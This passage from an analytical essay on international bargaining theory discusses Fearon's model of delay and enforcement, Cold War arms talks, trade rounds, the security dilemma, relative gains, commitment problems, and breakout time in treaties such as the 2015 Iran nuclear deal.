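The bias described in the previous section could be large. Suppose that a hundred pairs of states are each choosing between *x* and *y*, and that sixty pairs discount the future at 20% a year and forty at 10%. The sixty expect any deal to fail, so they never bargain seriously, while the forty bargain for years. A researcher who studies serious negotiations will find only the forty, and in all of them the governments argue about terms and worry little about cheating. The researcher may conclude that enforcement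 is a minor problem, although it prevented agreement in sixty of the hundred cases.

This selection effect limits what we can conclude from several well-known findings. Michael Webb, whom Fearon quotes, studied governments' attempts to coordinate economic policy and found that the main issue was who should bear the burden of adjusting, rather than fear of cheating. This is good evidence that governments fight over terms when they think an agreement would last, but it doesn't show how many agreements they never tried to negotiate.

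The bias can also affect negotiations that succeed. If a five-year lag limits two states to nearly equal shares, neither will bother demanding more. An observer will see them quickly agree on fair terms, and the records of the talks may contain no sign that any other terms would have collapsed.

### The disarmament talks of 1955

Fearon's main case is American and Soviet disarmament in the 1950s, and he disagrees about it with the political scientist Matthew Evangelista.

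On 10 May 1955, the Soviet Union submitted a proposal to reduce armaments and prohibit atomic weapons. Evangelista (1990) writes in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* that the two sides were by then close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but none followed. He concludes from declassified American documents that most American officials preferred the risks of an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with the Soviet Union. On this account, the game was Deadlock, so a strategy such as Tit-for-Tat could not have helped. He also criticizes theories that treat a government as a single actor, because they leave out the domestic pressures to build weapons.

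Fearon interprets the same refusal as a war of attrition. He relies on a June 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles held that the greater military potential of the United States gave it its maximum bargaining power, "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". On this reading, Dulles knew that the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to give way first and thought the eventual terms would be worth the wait.

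In Deadlock, each government is getting what it prefers, so there is no agreement for inspectors or institutions to save. In a war of attrition, both sides would gain by ending the arms race now, but they don't because each wants the other to make the concessions. The word "cheaply" supports Fearon's view, since it implies that Dulles would have given up the American advantage for enough in return.

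But a single memo is weak evidence about a whole government. Dulles also used arms negotiations to relieve pressure from the public and allies. Fearon himself attributes this motive to him for Open Skies, the 1955 American proposal that the two countries photograph each other's territory from the air. Evangelista accepts that Dulles and President Eisenhower saw the arms race as costly, but argues that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, did not and could block concessions. Fearon replies that the Chiefs had no formal veto, though they could testify against a policy in Congress. He concedes that if Eisenhower could not have overruled them, the treaty might have failed even without the decision to hold out, though that decision was enough to prevent it.

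Two parts of Fearon's account are also in tension. He thinks poor monitoring kept the talks of the 1950s from being serious, but in his model a state holds out only for a deal it expects the other side to keep. These claims are consistent if Dulles expected a weakened Soviet Union to eventually accept inspection and lower limits on its forces. The passages Fearon quotes do not show whether Dulles expected this.

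The case is evidence that some American leaders reasoned as Fearon's model assumes. A study that examined only fear of cheating would have missed this reasoning. The case does not show that a longer shadow of the future made these leaders hold out longer, because it includes no comparison with less patient leaders in the same position.

### Trade rounds, borders and currencies

Trade talks provide more cases in which governments plainly expected the result to bind them. In the Kennedy Round of GATT talks, negotiators made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American delegation's authority from Congress ran out. John Evans, whose history of the round Fearon quotes, thought the Americans had reason to postpone a final compromise until they were certain that no one would offer them more. The other delegations had hoped that the Americans, who needed the talks to succeed, would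 make further concessions.

In the later Uruguay Round, even deadlines set by Congress did not force a settlement. The United States and the European Community let three pass while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies. Talks on agriculture broke down in Brussels at the end of 1990. The Bush administration then won an extension until June 1993, but that date also passed without agreement.

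Fearon attributes this stubbornness to the strength of the trade rules, arguing that governments fought over the precise terms because they expected to live under them. This explanation is plausible, but he acknowledges that trade talks are also slow because the issues are complicated and each government has to assemble a coalition at home. These other explanations predict long negotiations over durable rules, as his theory does.

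A better test would compare agreements of different durations. Fearon makes this comparison only in broad terms, because he cannot measure how heavily leaders discount the future. Governments expect a border settlement to last, and border disputes can go on for decades. Russia and Japan have lost trade, investment and aid because of their dispute over the Kuril Islands. Civil wars are also often long, and the factions are fighting over a constitution that would govern them indefinitely. By contrast, central banks that agree to support a currency are cooperating on a short task, and they usually settle the terms quickly. In the model, too, a fixed end to the benefits shortens the contest, since a state that spends two years fighting over a three-year agreement has only one year of benefits left to win.

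The pattern is right, but territory and currency markets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. Land is hard to divide, and people attach national feeling to it. The winner of a civil war can use the state to destroy the loser, so the parties may be holding out because they do not believe any constitution would protect them. That is an enforcement problem, and Fearon agrees that it is crucial in these wars.

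He also identifies forces that shorten the contest when more than two states are involved. If one state holds out, the others may go ahead without it. When the European Community was negotiating the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own free-trade area whenever talks with Britain stalled. The risk of exclusion has the same effect as a higher discount rate, because the state that delays may never receive the better deal. The threat does not work against a state whose participation is essential, so it would have been of little use in arms control between two superpowers.

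Institutions can help as well. States that negotiate repeatedly under the same rules build up precedents, and a precedent may make one division seem the obvious choice. An institution can also make failure worse for the negotiators. Delegates to a GATT round had to worry about being blamed for damaging the whole trading system if the talks failed, and Fearon sees a similar pressure in the strategic arms talks, which both governments conducted before domestic audiences.

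### Attempts to measure the shadow of the future

In *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009) tried to measure the shadow of the future across many pairs of states. According to Dustin Tingley, they assumed that it is longer when two states belong to more of the same international organizations, when their economies are growing faster, and when their governments are further from an election. They then examined how the shadow of the future affects a state's decision to bargain.

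Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), welcomes the attempt but doubts that these measures capture only the shadow of the future. His doubt seems justified, because states that share many organizations also tend to have more to negotiate about and more places to do it, so they might bargain more often even if they were no more patient. A finding about whether states start talks also could not confirm Fearon's claim about delay, which concerns how long talks last. On his theory, a longer shadow should make serious talks more likely to begin, since more deals are then enforceable, and may make them slower to end.

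Tingley avoided the measurement problem by setting the odds of future dealings himself. He recruited 72 students and paid them according to their results. In each round, player A offered player B part of a resource worth 1. If B accepted, they divided it and might play another round. If B refused, each lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% in later rounds. In the first round, B therefore knew that A would soon grow stronger and make worse offers.

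Half of the students played a short game, in which the chance of another round was always 30%, and the other half played a long game, in which it was always 70%. Theory predicts that B should accept a good first offer in the short game and refuse every first offer in the long one, because the advantage that A is about to gain matters more when the game is likely to continue.

The students played the whole series of matches twice. In the first series, the group playing the short game refused 55% of first offers and the group playing the long game refused 54%. In the second series, the rates were 51% and 63%. Chance would produce a difference at least that large in the predicted direction about 8% of the time. The contrast in the second series was clearer for generous first offers of 0.7 or more, which students refused 35% of the time in the short game and 61% in the long one.

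The result goes in the direction the theory predicts, but the levels do not match. Students in the short game refused far more offers than predicted, partly because the offers were too low. In theory, A should have offered 0.73, but the average offer was only 0.63, even in the second series. Tingley attributes the change between the two series to learning. In a further trial, he had students in a game-theory class play either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9% more likely to refuse, but the margin of error included no difference.

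The experiment shows that the prospect of future dealings can make people reject an offer that would have avoided a costly fight. It does not test the contest over *x* and *y*, because Tingley based his game on an earlier model of Fearon's, about states that attack because their rival is growing stronger, and his players could not wait for a better offer. In both theories, a long future raises the stakes of the present bargain. Testing whether patience lengthens a standoff between rivals of steady strength would require a different experiment.

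### What happens when any offer is possible

The formula for delay rests on strong assumptions, including that the states can choose only *x* or *y*. They could also enforce many deals in between, such as an equal split (0.5). If either state could propose that split, it is unclear why both would wait for years.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which two players take turns to propose any division they like. If each knows how the other values time and money, they normally agree at once, whatever the discount rate. A player can work out the least that its opponent would accept instead of waiting, and gains nothing by putting off that offer. The delays of the two-deal model disappear. (Later work by Perry and Reny found that some delay can return if the players need time to react to an offer.)

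Even with only two deals, the states can agree without delay. If state 2 is certain that state 1 will never give in, its best choice is to concede immediately, and this is also an equilibrium at any discount rate. Fearon's formula describes the equilibria in which neither state concedes at the start, which are the most wasteful.

In those equilibria, the state that suffers more from delay can also be more likely to win, which is hard to believe of real bargaining. Suppose that state 2's cost of non-agreement doubles from 0.5 to 1 in the invented case, while state 1's stays the same. To keep state 2 willing to wait, state 1 must now concede at a rate of 20% a year, while state 2 still concedes at 11.7%. State 2 therefore wins about 63% of the time.

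Fearon has a better version, in which each state knows its own loss from non-agreement but not its rival's. Each of the two deals now gives everything to a different state, and each state's loss lies somewhere between 1 and 2, with all values equally likely. At a discount rate of 10%, a state with a loss of 2 gives in at once. A state with a loss of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one with a loss of 1.1 for about seventeen. The state that delay hurts less now wins, as common sense would suggest. Waiting also has a purpose, because it is the only convincing way for a state to show that delay hurts it little. Any state could claim this, but one with a large loss would give in sooner.

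A lower discount rate still lengthens the contest, since a patient state has to wait longer to prove the same thing. Fearon puts the expected delay at about 1/*r*, or ten years at a 10% discount rate, but that is roughly the average time at which the more stubborn state would give in. Agreement comes when the less stubborn state gives in, after about 0.3/*r*, or three years. Either way, halving the discount rate doubles the delay.

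Fearon also uses private information to answer the objection about free offers. When states do not know each other's limits, an early offer of an equal split can look weak, and the other side may wait for something better. Whether this leads to long delays depends on the model. Economists have shown that the two sides agree almost at once when delay does them little harm, provided that one side makes all the offers, only the other has private information, and both know that a mutually beneficial deal exists. Most diplomacy does not meet those conditions. When both sides can make offers, some equilibria have quick agreement and others have long delay. The strongest result in Fearon's favour is from Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, who found that when players are unsure about each other's bargaining strategies and offers can follow one another rapidly, bargaining becomes a war of attrition under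 almost any rules.

Fearon adds that governments often don't make a smooth series of offers. A new proposal may require months of argument among ministries and interest groups, so leaders tend to stay with the one they have. He also notes that models of attrition have explained the data on labour strikes better than models with continuous offers.

Fearon's claim holds in a weaker form than the formula suggests. A long shadow of the future can produce a costly standoff, and is more likely to when each side is unsure of the other's limits. But Fearon predicts standoffs in only some of the cases where states are patient. The exact figures, such as 4.3 and 8.6 years, come from one equilibrium of a simplified game.

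### Bargaining over enforcement itself

In Fearon's model, the parties don't bargain over the response lag or the penalty for cheating. In real arms talks, they negotiate inspection and penalties along with the limits on weapons, so bargaining and enforcement are more closely connected than in the model.

This gives a state a way to protect its share. Suppose inspection could cut the lag from four years to three, again at a discount rate of 10%. With inspection, state 2 would honour a share of 0.2, so state 1 can hold out for 0.8. Without inspection, state 2 would cheat on any share below 0.324, and state 1, knowing this, has no reason to demand 0.8. By refusing inspection, state 2 rules out the deal it fears most, but it also gives up its own hope of getting 0.8, since state 1 would cheat on a share of 0.2 as well. A state that expected to lose the contest might therefore refuse inspection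 even if it had no wish to cheat.

Acceptance may not end the bargaining either. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay 2013) examines what happens when a state can withdraw its offer after learning that the other side has accepted. It finds that the ability to withdraw does not lead to greater demands, even though a state might take every acceptance as a sign that it should have asked for more. This somewhat favors the two-phase model, because a state's ability to take back a promise does not necessarily upset the bargain.

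Expectations about future talks can also decide whether the present agreement lasts. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, modelled countries that cannot commit themselves for long and cannot reward or punish one another. The countries can only talk and form beliefs about what would happen if they reopened negotiations. They may reach an effective agreement, after a series of weak ones that soon collapse, if they are patient and believe that cooperation is possible but hard to achieve. If they thought a new agreement would be easy to reach, they would have little reason to preserve the one they had. The prospect of renewed bargaining therefore helps sustain the agreement, as a penalty does in Fearon's model.

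The economists David Miller and Joel Watson took the connection further in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Bargaining* (2013). In their model, players can pay each other, and they bargain at the start of every round over how to play from then on. Fearon treats the cost of non-agreement as given, but here what the players do when bargaining fails is part of the equilibrium. They generally can't get the best results from agreement unless they expect poor results from disagreement. The expected consequences of disagreement therefore affect both who gets what and whether anyone cheats.

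This gives arms negotiators a reason to settle limits and inspection together. If two governments fix the limits first, the one with the lower limit may have accepted it only because it expected weak inspection. It may then try to renegotiate the limits as soon as its rival asks for inspectors.

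## When the parties value security differently

In the invented case, both states lose the same amount when they fail to cooperate, and each is certain that the other will keep any deal worth keeping. Few real rivals are so alike. A government that seems to care more about security than its rival may be easier to attack, more willing to pay for weapons, or more suspicious. Each of these can lead to the same demands in negotiations, but each changes the enforceable terms differently.

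*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) distinguishes how vulnerable a state is from how vulnerable its leaders feel. The security dilemma is the situation in which measures that make one state safer make others less safe. A state is vulnerable if it would suffer badly from holding back while its rival did not. But leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, and two governments in the same position may feel it differently. One may be willing to give up more for a little extra safety, or may think the other side more likely to turn on it. Jervis treats these as separate parts of a state's subjective security demands.

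### Vulnerability and suspicion

After the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, Britain and Austria wanted different rules for enforcing the peace because they were not equally exposed to danger. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had shown its intentions and still stop it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in serious danger by the time an aggressor's plans were clear. A revolution abroad might also have encouraged groups inside Austria to rise. Metternich, who directed Austrian foreign policy, therefore claimed a right to supervise the governments of smaller states, but British leaders rejected this claim. Austria also wanted the great powers' congresses to regulate most disputes, while Britain preferred a looser system.

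Fearon's condition for an enforceable deal does not depend on how much a victim of cheating loses, because each state is sure the other will comply. Jervis thinks fear of that loss drives the security dilemma more than anything else. Both can be right, because the loss matters as soon as a state doubts that the other will comply.

Suppose a state thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will cheat from the first day. A state that complies while its rival cheats loses *b* a year until its response takes effect. If both cheat, each loses only its cost of non-agreement, *c*. With a three-year lag and a discount rate of 10%, the smallest share the state will honour was 0.148 without any doubt. If the rival complies, complying is better than cheating by (*z* − 0.148)/*r* in present value. If the rival cheats, complying is worse by (*b* − *c*)(1 − e^(−*r*Δ))/*r*. Weighting these by their chances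 gives

smallest share = 0.148 + (*b* − *c*)(1 − e^(−*r*Δ)) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

The table compares a resilient state, which would lose 3 a year while its rival cheated, with a vulnerable one, which would lose 10. The cost of non-agreement is 0.5 for both.

| Chance that the rival cheats from the start | Smallest share a resilient state will honour | Smallest share a vulnerable state will honour |
|---|---|---|
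| 0% | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| 5% | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| 10% | 0.220 | 0.422 |
| 20% | 0.310 | 0.764 |

Vulnerability and suspicion undermine an agreement when they occur together. A vulnerable state that trusts its rival needs no better terms than a resilient one, and a resilient state can tolerate some suspicion. But if both states are vulnerable and each sees more than about a one-in-eight chance that the other will cheat, they cannot enforce even an equal split.

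Governments can therefore disagree about an agreement even when they agree about the enemy's character. When Americans argued over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would make catastrophe almost certain. The argument was about American vulnerability, so evidence about Soviet intentions would not have settled it.

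Britain and France disagreed about Germany between the world wars for other reasons. According to Jervis, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did throughout the period. In the years just after the First World War, France was also willing to sacrifice more for safety, so it kept a larger army and responded quickly to German assertiveness. The British thought conciliation could turn Germany into a supporter of the existing order. Jervis declines to say how much security a state ought to seek. Seeking a lot can start an arms race with a state that only wanted to be safe, as France may have done in the 1920s, while seeking little can lead a state to try to appease an aggressor, as Britain did in the 1930s.

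### What a state will pay for security

How much a state will give up for security affects bargaining mainly by changing how badly it would fare without an agreement. An arms race hurts a government more if it has urgent needs at home, because each new weapon uses money it wants for those needs. Jervis adds that such a government also gains less from exploiting its rival. The reverse is true of a government that values arms for their own sake, perhaps because of pressure from the industries that make them.

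Suppose state 1's cost of non-agreement falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and state 2's rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the total is still 1, and the lag remains three years. State 1 now needs a share of at least 0.370 to comply, while state 2 will comply even with a share of zero. The range of enforceable values of *z* therefore shifts from 0.148–0.852 to 0.370–1, in favour of the state with the lower cost of non-agreement. Fearon describes that state as the more powerful one on the issue, whatever the size of its army, because it has less to lose by walking away.

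This can end bargaining quickly. When the states were alike, they could expect to spend 4.3 years settling whether state 1 got 0.8 or 0.2. Now state 1 would cheat on a deal that gave it only 0.2, so state 2 can't get 0.8 by waiting and might as well accept 0.2 immediately.

The stronger party can also use its position again after the agreement takes effect. Jervis recalls that Charles de Gaulle, the French president, successfully threatened to break up the European Common Market unless his partners gave him what he wanted. A government that foresees such threats may avoid becoming dependent on cooperation, even if cooperation would make it richer.

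A strong desire for security makes going without an agreement more acceptable to leaders who believe that more weapons will make them safer. But if they expect their rival to match every weapon, the same desire makes an arms race look worse. Jervis observes that leaders who do not understand the security dilemma consider only the money when they build up their arms, and so set their security demands too high. Two governments could therefore care equally about safety and still differ greatly in how much they want an agreement.

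### Trading one concession for another

Some differences in how the parties value security give them more to share. Suppose a treaty covers bombers and submarines. State 1 values getting the limits it wants at 0.7 a year for bombers and 0.3 for submarines, while state 2 values them at 0.3 and 0.7. Each state gets 0.5 if they split both issues evenly, but 0.7 if state 1 gets the limits it wants on bombers and state 2 gets the limits it wants on submarines.

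The trade also makes the treaty easier to enforce, because each side now has more to lose. With the original losses from non-agreement, an equal split fails once the response lag passes 5.1 years. If each side would instead lose 0.7, the states can tolerate a lag of about 6.5 years, provided the trade does not also raise the gain from cheating.

A state may even want to give its rival something without getting anything in return. Around 1960, some American defence analysts thought the United States and the Soviet Union would both be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. The United States would lose some of its power to coerce, but a less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less reason to fear cooperation. In the table above, this is a move from the right-hand column to the middle one.

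Differences over timing can help similarly within a country. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how presidents can win support for a treaty from people with incompatible goals, because some expect their benefits soon and others much later. For example, advocates of disarmament often accept a modest treaty as one step in a long programme, while people worried about a particular weapon want a lasting limit on it now.

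### Ships and bases in the Pacific

Equal numbers do not necessarily give two states equal security. Before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls Grey's argument half correct. Grey saw why Britain needed the larger fleet and would have feared equality, but the British often forgot that such a fleet left Germany exposed, since it could seize German colonies and stop German trade.

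The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with a similar problem in the Pacific. It allowed Japan six tons of battleship for every ten allowed to the United States and to Britain. Japan's navy had wanted seven, and distance made the difference important. Suppose the United States could use only two-thirds of its battleship strength near Japan, because it had another ocean to guard and a long way to sail. It would have had an advantage there of about 6.7 to 6 under the treaty, but Japan would have been slightly stronger if it had been allowed seven.

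The treaty also limited fortified bases. If the United States could use only half its strength near Japan without a defended base there, rather than two-thirds, Japan would have had a 6 to 5 advantage in its own waters, even at the lower ratio. A Japanese fleet that lost half its strength on the way to the American coast would have faced odds of 3 to 10. These fractions are invented, but they show how limiting ships and bases together could make both countries safer at home, which no ratio of ships could do alone. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the treaty's aim as favouring defence over attack in the Pacific.

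The bargain had a drawback for the United States, which had held the Philippines since 1898. The islands were far from the American coast and close to Japan. Jervis quotes the historian William Braisted, who judged that after the United States conquered them, neither country could protect its territories by military means without weakening the other's defences. A Japanese fleet strong enough to keep Japan safe was also strong enough to threaten Manila.

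The ratio also gave the two Western powers the advantage they wanted over Japan. Ramsay MacDonald, a British prime minister between the wars, assured the Japanese that nobody wanted them to be insecure. Jervis replies that British wishes were irrelevant, because Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could threaten another country's coast and trade.

### Overstating one's needs

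A rival cannot easily tell whether a demand such as ten to seven reflects a real need or a bargaining position, so a government may exaggerate its needs to win better terms.

In the invented case, both states again have a cost of non-agreement of 0.5, so each would honour a deal that gave it a share of at least 0.148. If state 1 bluffs and convinces state 2 that its cost is only 0.2, state 2 will think that state 1 would cheat on any share below 0.370, and will offer more. But if both states claim a cost of zero and each believes the other, each will seem to need a share of 0.518, and they will conclude that no deal can last, although many could.

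Jervis suggests that a state can reassure its rival by stressing how much it gains from cooperation, since the rival will then expect it to comply. But he warns that this may also imply that the state is gaining more than its share. The rival can then ask for a larger share for itself and threaten to leave the agreement if the state refuses.

States can exaggerate without meaning to. Winston Churchill, as head of the British navy, argued that Britain had to consider the warships of many small states because an enemy might acquire them. If every state plans this way, no treaty can meet all their demands. For example, three equally important states cannot each have a fleet as large as the other two combined. Jervis concludes that security demands are compatible only if most states expect to have allies and few enemies.

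### Relative gains

A state may also object to a deal from which it gains, because its rival gains more. The rival might turn its larger gain into military or bargaining power, and no higher authority would stop it. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) against scholars who believed that institutions could help states cooperate without such an authority. He held that they had misunderstood how its absence discourages cooperation.

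Grieco expressed this concern as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is a state's own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the state minds the gap. If *k* is 0.5, a state that gets 0.4 while its partner gets 0.6 values the deal at 0.3.

In the invented case, even a small *k* greatly narrows the range of terms the states can enforce. Suppose a victim of cheating loses 3 a year while the cheater gains 2. If *k* is 0.1 for both states, they can enforce only divisions from 0.315 to 0.685, compared with 0.148 to 0.852 when *k* is 0. If *k* is 0.2, the range is 0.434 to 0.566, and above about 0.27 they can enforce no division at all. The range narrows because the state with the smaller share minds being behind, and because a cheater values its lead of 5 over the victim as well as its own gain.

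The political scientist Duncan Snidal replied that this concern weakens as the number of states grows. A state that refuses a profitable deal to avoid falling behind one partner may fall behind everyone else. This is a good answer for trade among many countries, but it helps little with two dominant military rivals. Snidal also asked why the parties could not divide the gains so that neither became stronger relative to the other. As Fearon reports, Grieco answered that real states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely solve the problem through bargaining.

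Robert Powell, another political scientist, objected to treating concern about relative gains as a fixed preference. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but a rival may be able to use its larger gain in a later attack. If the expected losses from war are low enough to make it a real option, a state has to worry about the gap. If they are too high, it can accept the smaller share. Powell's approach seems better than a constant *k* because it explains why the same government might ignore a gap with one partner and fear it with another. In a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important sources of concern. He was harder on Snidal, whose assumptions he thought avoided the realist argument altogether.

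Hard bargaining alone does not show that a state fears what its partner would do with its share. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes, any division of a good is relative, since one side's larger share is the other's smaller one. A state will want more whether or not it has this fear. Fearon therefore asks for evidence that leaders expected a specific disadvantage to expose them to military danger or economic extortion. He finds little such evidence in the trade disputes that Grieco and the political scientist Michael Mastanduno studied. Mastanduno wrote that the immediate concern in his cases was economic well-being rather than military security.

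### When a deal changes future power

Fearon regards a genuine relative-gains problem as a commitment problem. The party that a deal strengthens cannot commit to not using its new strength to demand more. Tit-for-Tat does not solve this, because the deal weakens the party that would have to retaliate.

Fearon set out the general argument in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), which asks why states fight when war is costly and a settlement could leave both better off. His explanations include private information and states' inability to commit themselves to a settlement that both would prefer. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that widely used textbooks have since replaced the older view, in which states simply seek victory, with the view of war as a failure of bargaining.

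In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell considers two states that can divide a territory or fight over it. If state A wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value, A expects to get *p*(1 − *d*) of the original value from fighting. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year, A has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the value. Each state then expects 0.4 a year from war, and both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

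Now suppose that a proposed deal would raise A's chance of winning to 0.9 after a year. A could then get 0.72 a year by fighting, so it would insist on at least that much, and B could keep at most 0.28. At a discount rate of 10%, B compares the following:

- War now is worth 0.4/0.1, or 4.
- Peace is worth at most about 3.5, even if A gives B everything for the first year and then lets it keep 0.28 for good.

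B therefore fights, although peace would preserve a total value of 10 and war would leave only 8. If A could bind itself to give B 0.45 a year forever, B would get 4.5 and A would get 5.5, which is better for both than war. But B knows that A would demand new terms after a year. For the same reason, B might refuse the deal in an arms negotiation instead of starting a war.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in ten equal yearly steps, B could wait a year and still fight from nearly the same position. A could persuade B to wait by giving it about 70% of the first year's benefit, and could keep the peace in later years with further concessions. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war in several apparently different situations, including preventive wars and bargaining over strategically important land, such as Czechoslovakia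 in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up such land strengthens its rival, which may then ask for more.

Powell (1996) found that the risk of war depends on the gap between the existing division of benefits and the division that force would probably produce. If the parties' relative power changes but their shares don't, the risk of war can therefore rise even though neither has broken their agreement.

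Better information does not always help in these cases. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it grew surer of Hitler's aims. By August 1939, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. With much of their doubt gone, British leaders found that they preferred war to meeting his demands.

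Powell also describes how the cost of deterrence can give states a reason to fight even when power isn't shifting. Suppose the two states divide the territory equally and are equally likely to win a war, but each must spend 0.15 a year on arms to keep the other from attacking. Each then gets 0.35 a year from peace, but would get 0.4 from war if the winner could stop arming. If a treaty cut the necessary spending to 0.05 without changing their chances in a war, each would get 0.45 from peace and prefer it.

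Arms control can address shifting power more directly. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state does not reassure its rival by limiting its own future strength, and notes that states sometimes create demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programmes for this purpose. If A could hold its future chance of winning to 0.7 instead of 0.9, it could demand only 0.56 a year by threatening war. B could then keep up to 0.44, more than the 0.4 it expects from fighting now. But A might later be tempted to exceed the limit, and B would have to detect the breach and respond while it still had a good chance of winning.

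## Reaction time and the danger of sudden breakout

A state that discovers a violation can prevent the harm only if its response lag is shorter than the breakout time. Breakout time is how long the violator needs to turn the violation into a decisive advantage.

Fearon's condition leaves out breakout because a cheater in his model cannot win during the lag. In the invented case with a three-year lag, cheating is worth about 1.5 to a state and an equal share is worth 5, so the state complies. But if a cheater that breaks out before the other side responds keeps its gain of 2 a year permanently, that gain is worth 20 at a discount rate of 10%. A state will then cheat on an equal split if it thinks its chance of breaking out in time is above about 19%. Above about 46%, it would cheat even if the deal gave it the whole benefit, so no change in the terms could make it comply.

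### Where the time goes

The victim has to detect the violation, decide what to do, and then do something that works. Suppose a state secretly building banned missiles needs 12 months to build enough to disarm its rival. The table shows the month in which each stage ends, first when the rival's government decides quickly and then when it argues about the evidence.

| Stage | Quick decision | Disputed evidence |
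|---|---|---|
| The rival detects the work | 4 | 4 |
| The rival's government decides to respond | 6 | 10 |
| The response takes effect | 11 | 15 |
| The violator breaks out | 12 | 12 |

Monitoring is equally good in both columns, but the response in the second comes three months late. A month saved at any stage is worth the same, although the stages affect one another. The earliest signs of a violation are usually ambiguous, so a government that detects a violation sooner may spend longer arguing about it.

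Decisions can be especially slow when a treaty has many members. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, observes that a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Allies may also doubt the evidence. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts thinks this failure damaged trust in later American claims.

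### Why a resilient state can wait

A state that can survive being cheated does not have to guess what its rival will do. Jervis argues that this changes the game from one in which both players choose simultaneously to one in which a player can choose after seeing the other's move.

In the Stag Hunt with missiles, a state that limited while its rival built got 0, so it did better by limiting only if it thought the rival was more than two-thirds likely to limit too. Now suppose the state can notice the rival's missiles and build its own in time, with a small loss from starting late. It then gets 1.8 instead of 0, compared with 2 if it had built from the start, so it does better by limiting if it thinks the rival is more than one-sixth likely to limit. The threshold falls even though the rival is no more trustworthy, because wrongly trusting it now lowers the state's payoff by 0.2 rather than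 2.

Such a state can keep fewer weapons in peacetime, which makes it less threatening to its neighbours, and mobilize when war looks likely or even after it starts. But Jervis warns against resilience that comes from being much stronger than everyone else, because a state that loses little when cooperation ends has little reason to behave well. He thinks it is best when a state can survive being cheated but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation collapsed.

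### How an agreement can change the timing

Some agreements limit the forces that are most useful for a sudden attack. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and capped artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. An army needs these weapons to seize ground quickly. An alliance that wanted to attack with more than the treaty allowed would first have had to build them or bring them in from elsewhere, which takes time and is hard to hide.

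Distance has a similar effect. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel kept Egypt's heavy forces in the western Sinai, so an armoured division would have had to cross more than 100 kilometres of desert to reach Israel.

Advance notice helps governments interpret troop movements. An agreement that European and North American states reached in Stockholm in 1986 required governments to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Before this, a large troop movement might have been either an exercise or the start of an invasion. Afterwards, an unannounced movement of that size was itself a violation, so other governments had a reason to act without first determining its purpose. The idea of organized warning dates back at least to 1958, when the Soviet Union proposed aerial reconnaissance and observation posts along the border between East and West at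 talks in Geneva, according to a declassified history from the NRO, the US agency that runs spy satellites.

Agreements can also make an attacker less sure of success. In his 1960 Daedalus article, Schelling suggested that the two sides might ban tests of large weapons against underground missile sites, so that neither could predict how well a surprise attack would work. But he warned that new technology could quickly reverse the effect of any such measure. A satellite that both sides welcomed for its warnings might prove a year later to be better at finding targets for an attacker.

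Finally, an agreement can let each side keep a reserve, such as trained crews or an idle factory. In the timeline above, a reserve that cut the last stage from five months to one would bring the response forward to month 11 even after the long argument. But the same reserve also gives a head start to a side that decides to cheat.

### Iran and the one-year target

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six major powers explicitly targeted breakout time. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, up from an estimated two to three months before the deal. Breakout in this sense is narrower than gaining a decisive advantage, since Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into a bomb.

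The time depends on how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) a country runs and on what it feeds into them. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that bombs need, and bomb-grade uranium about 90%. Most of the work comes early. By 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors, the centrifuges have done almost three-quarters of it, and by 60% they have done nearly all of it. The agreement therefore restricted both the machines and the material:

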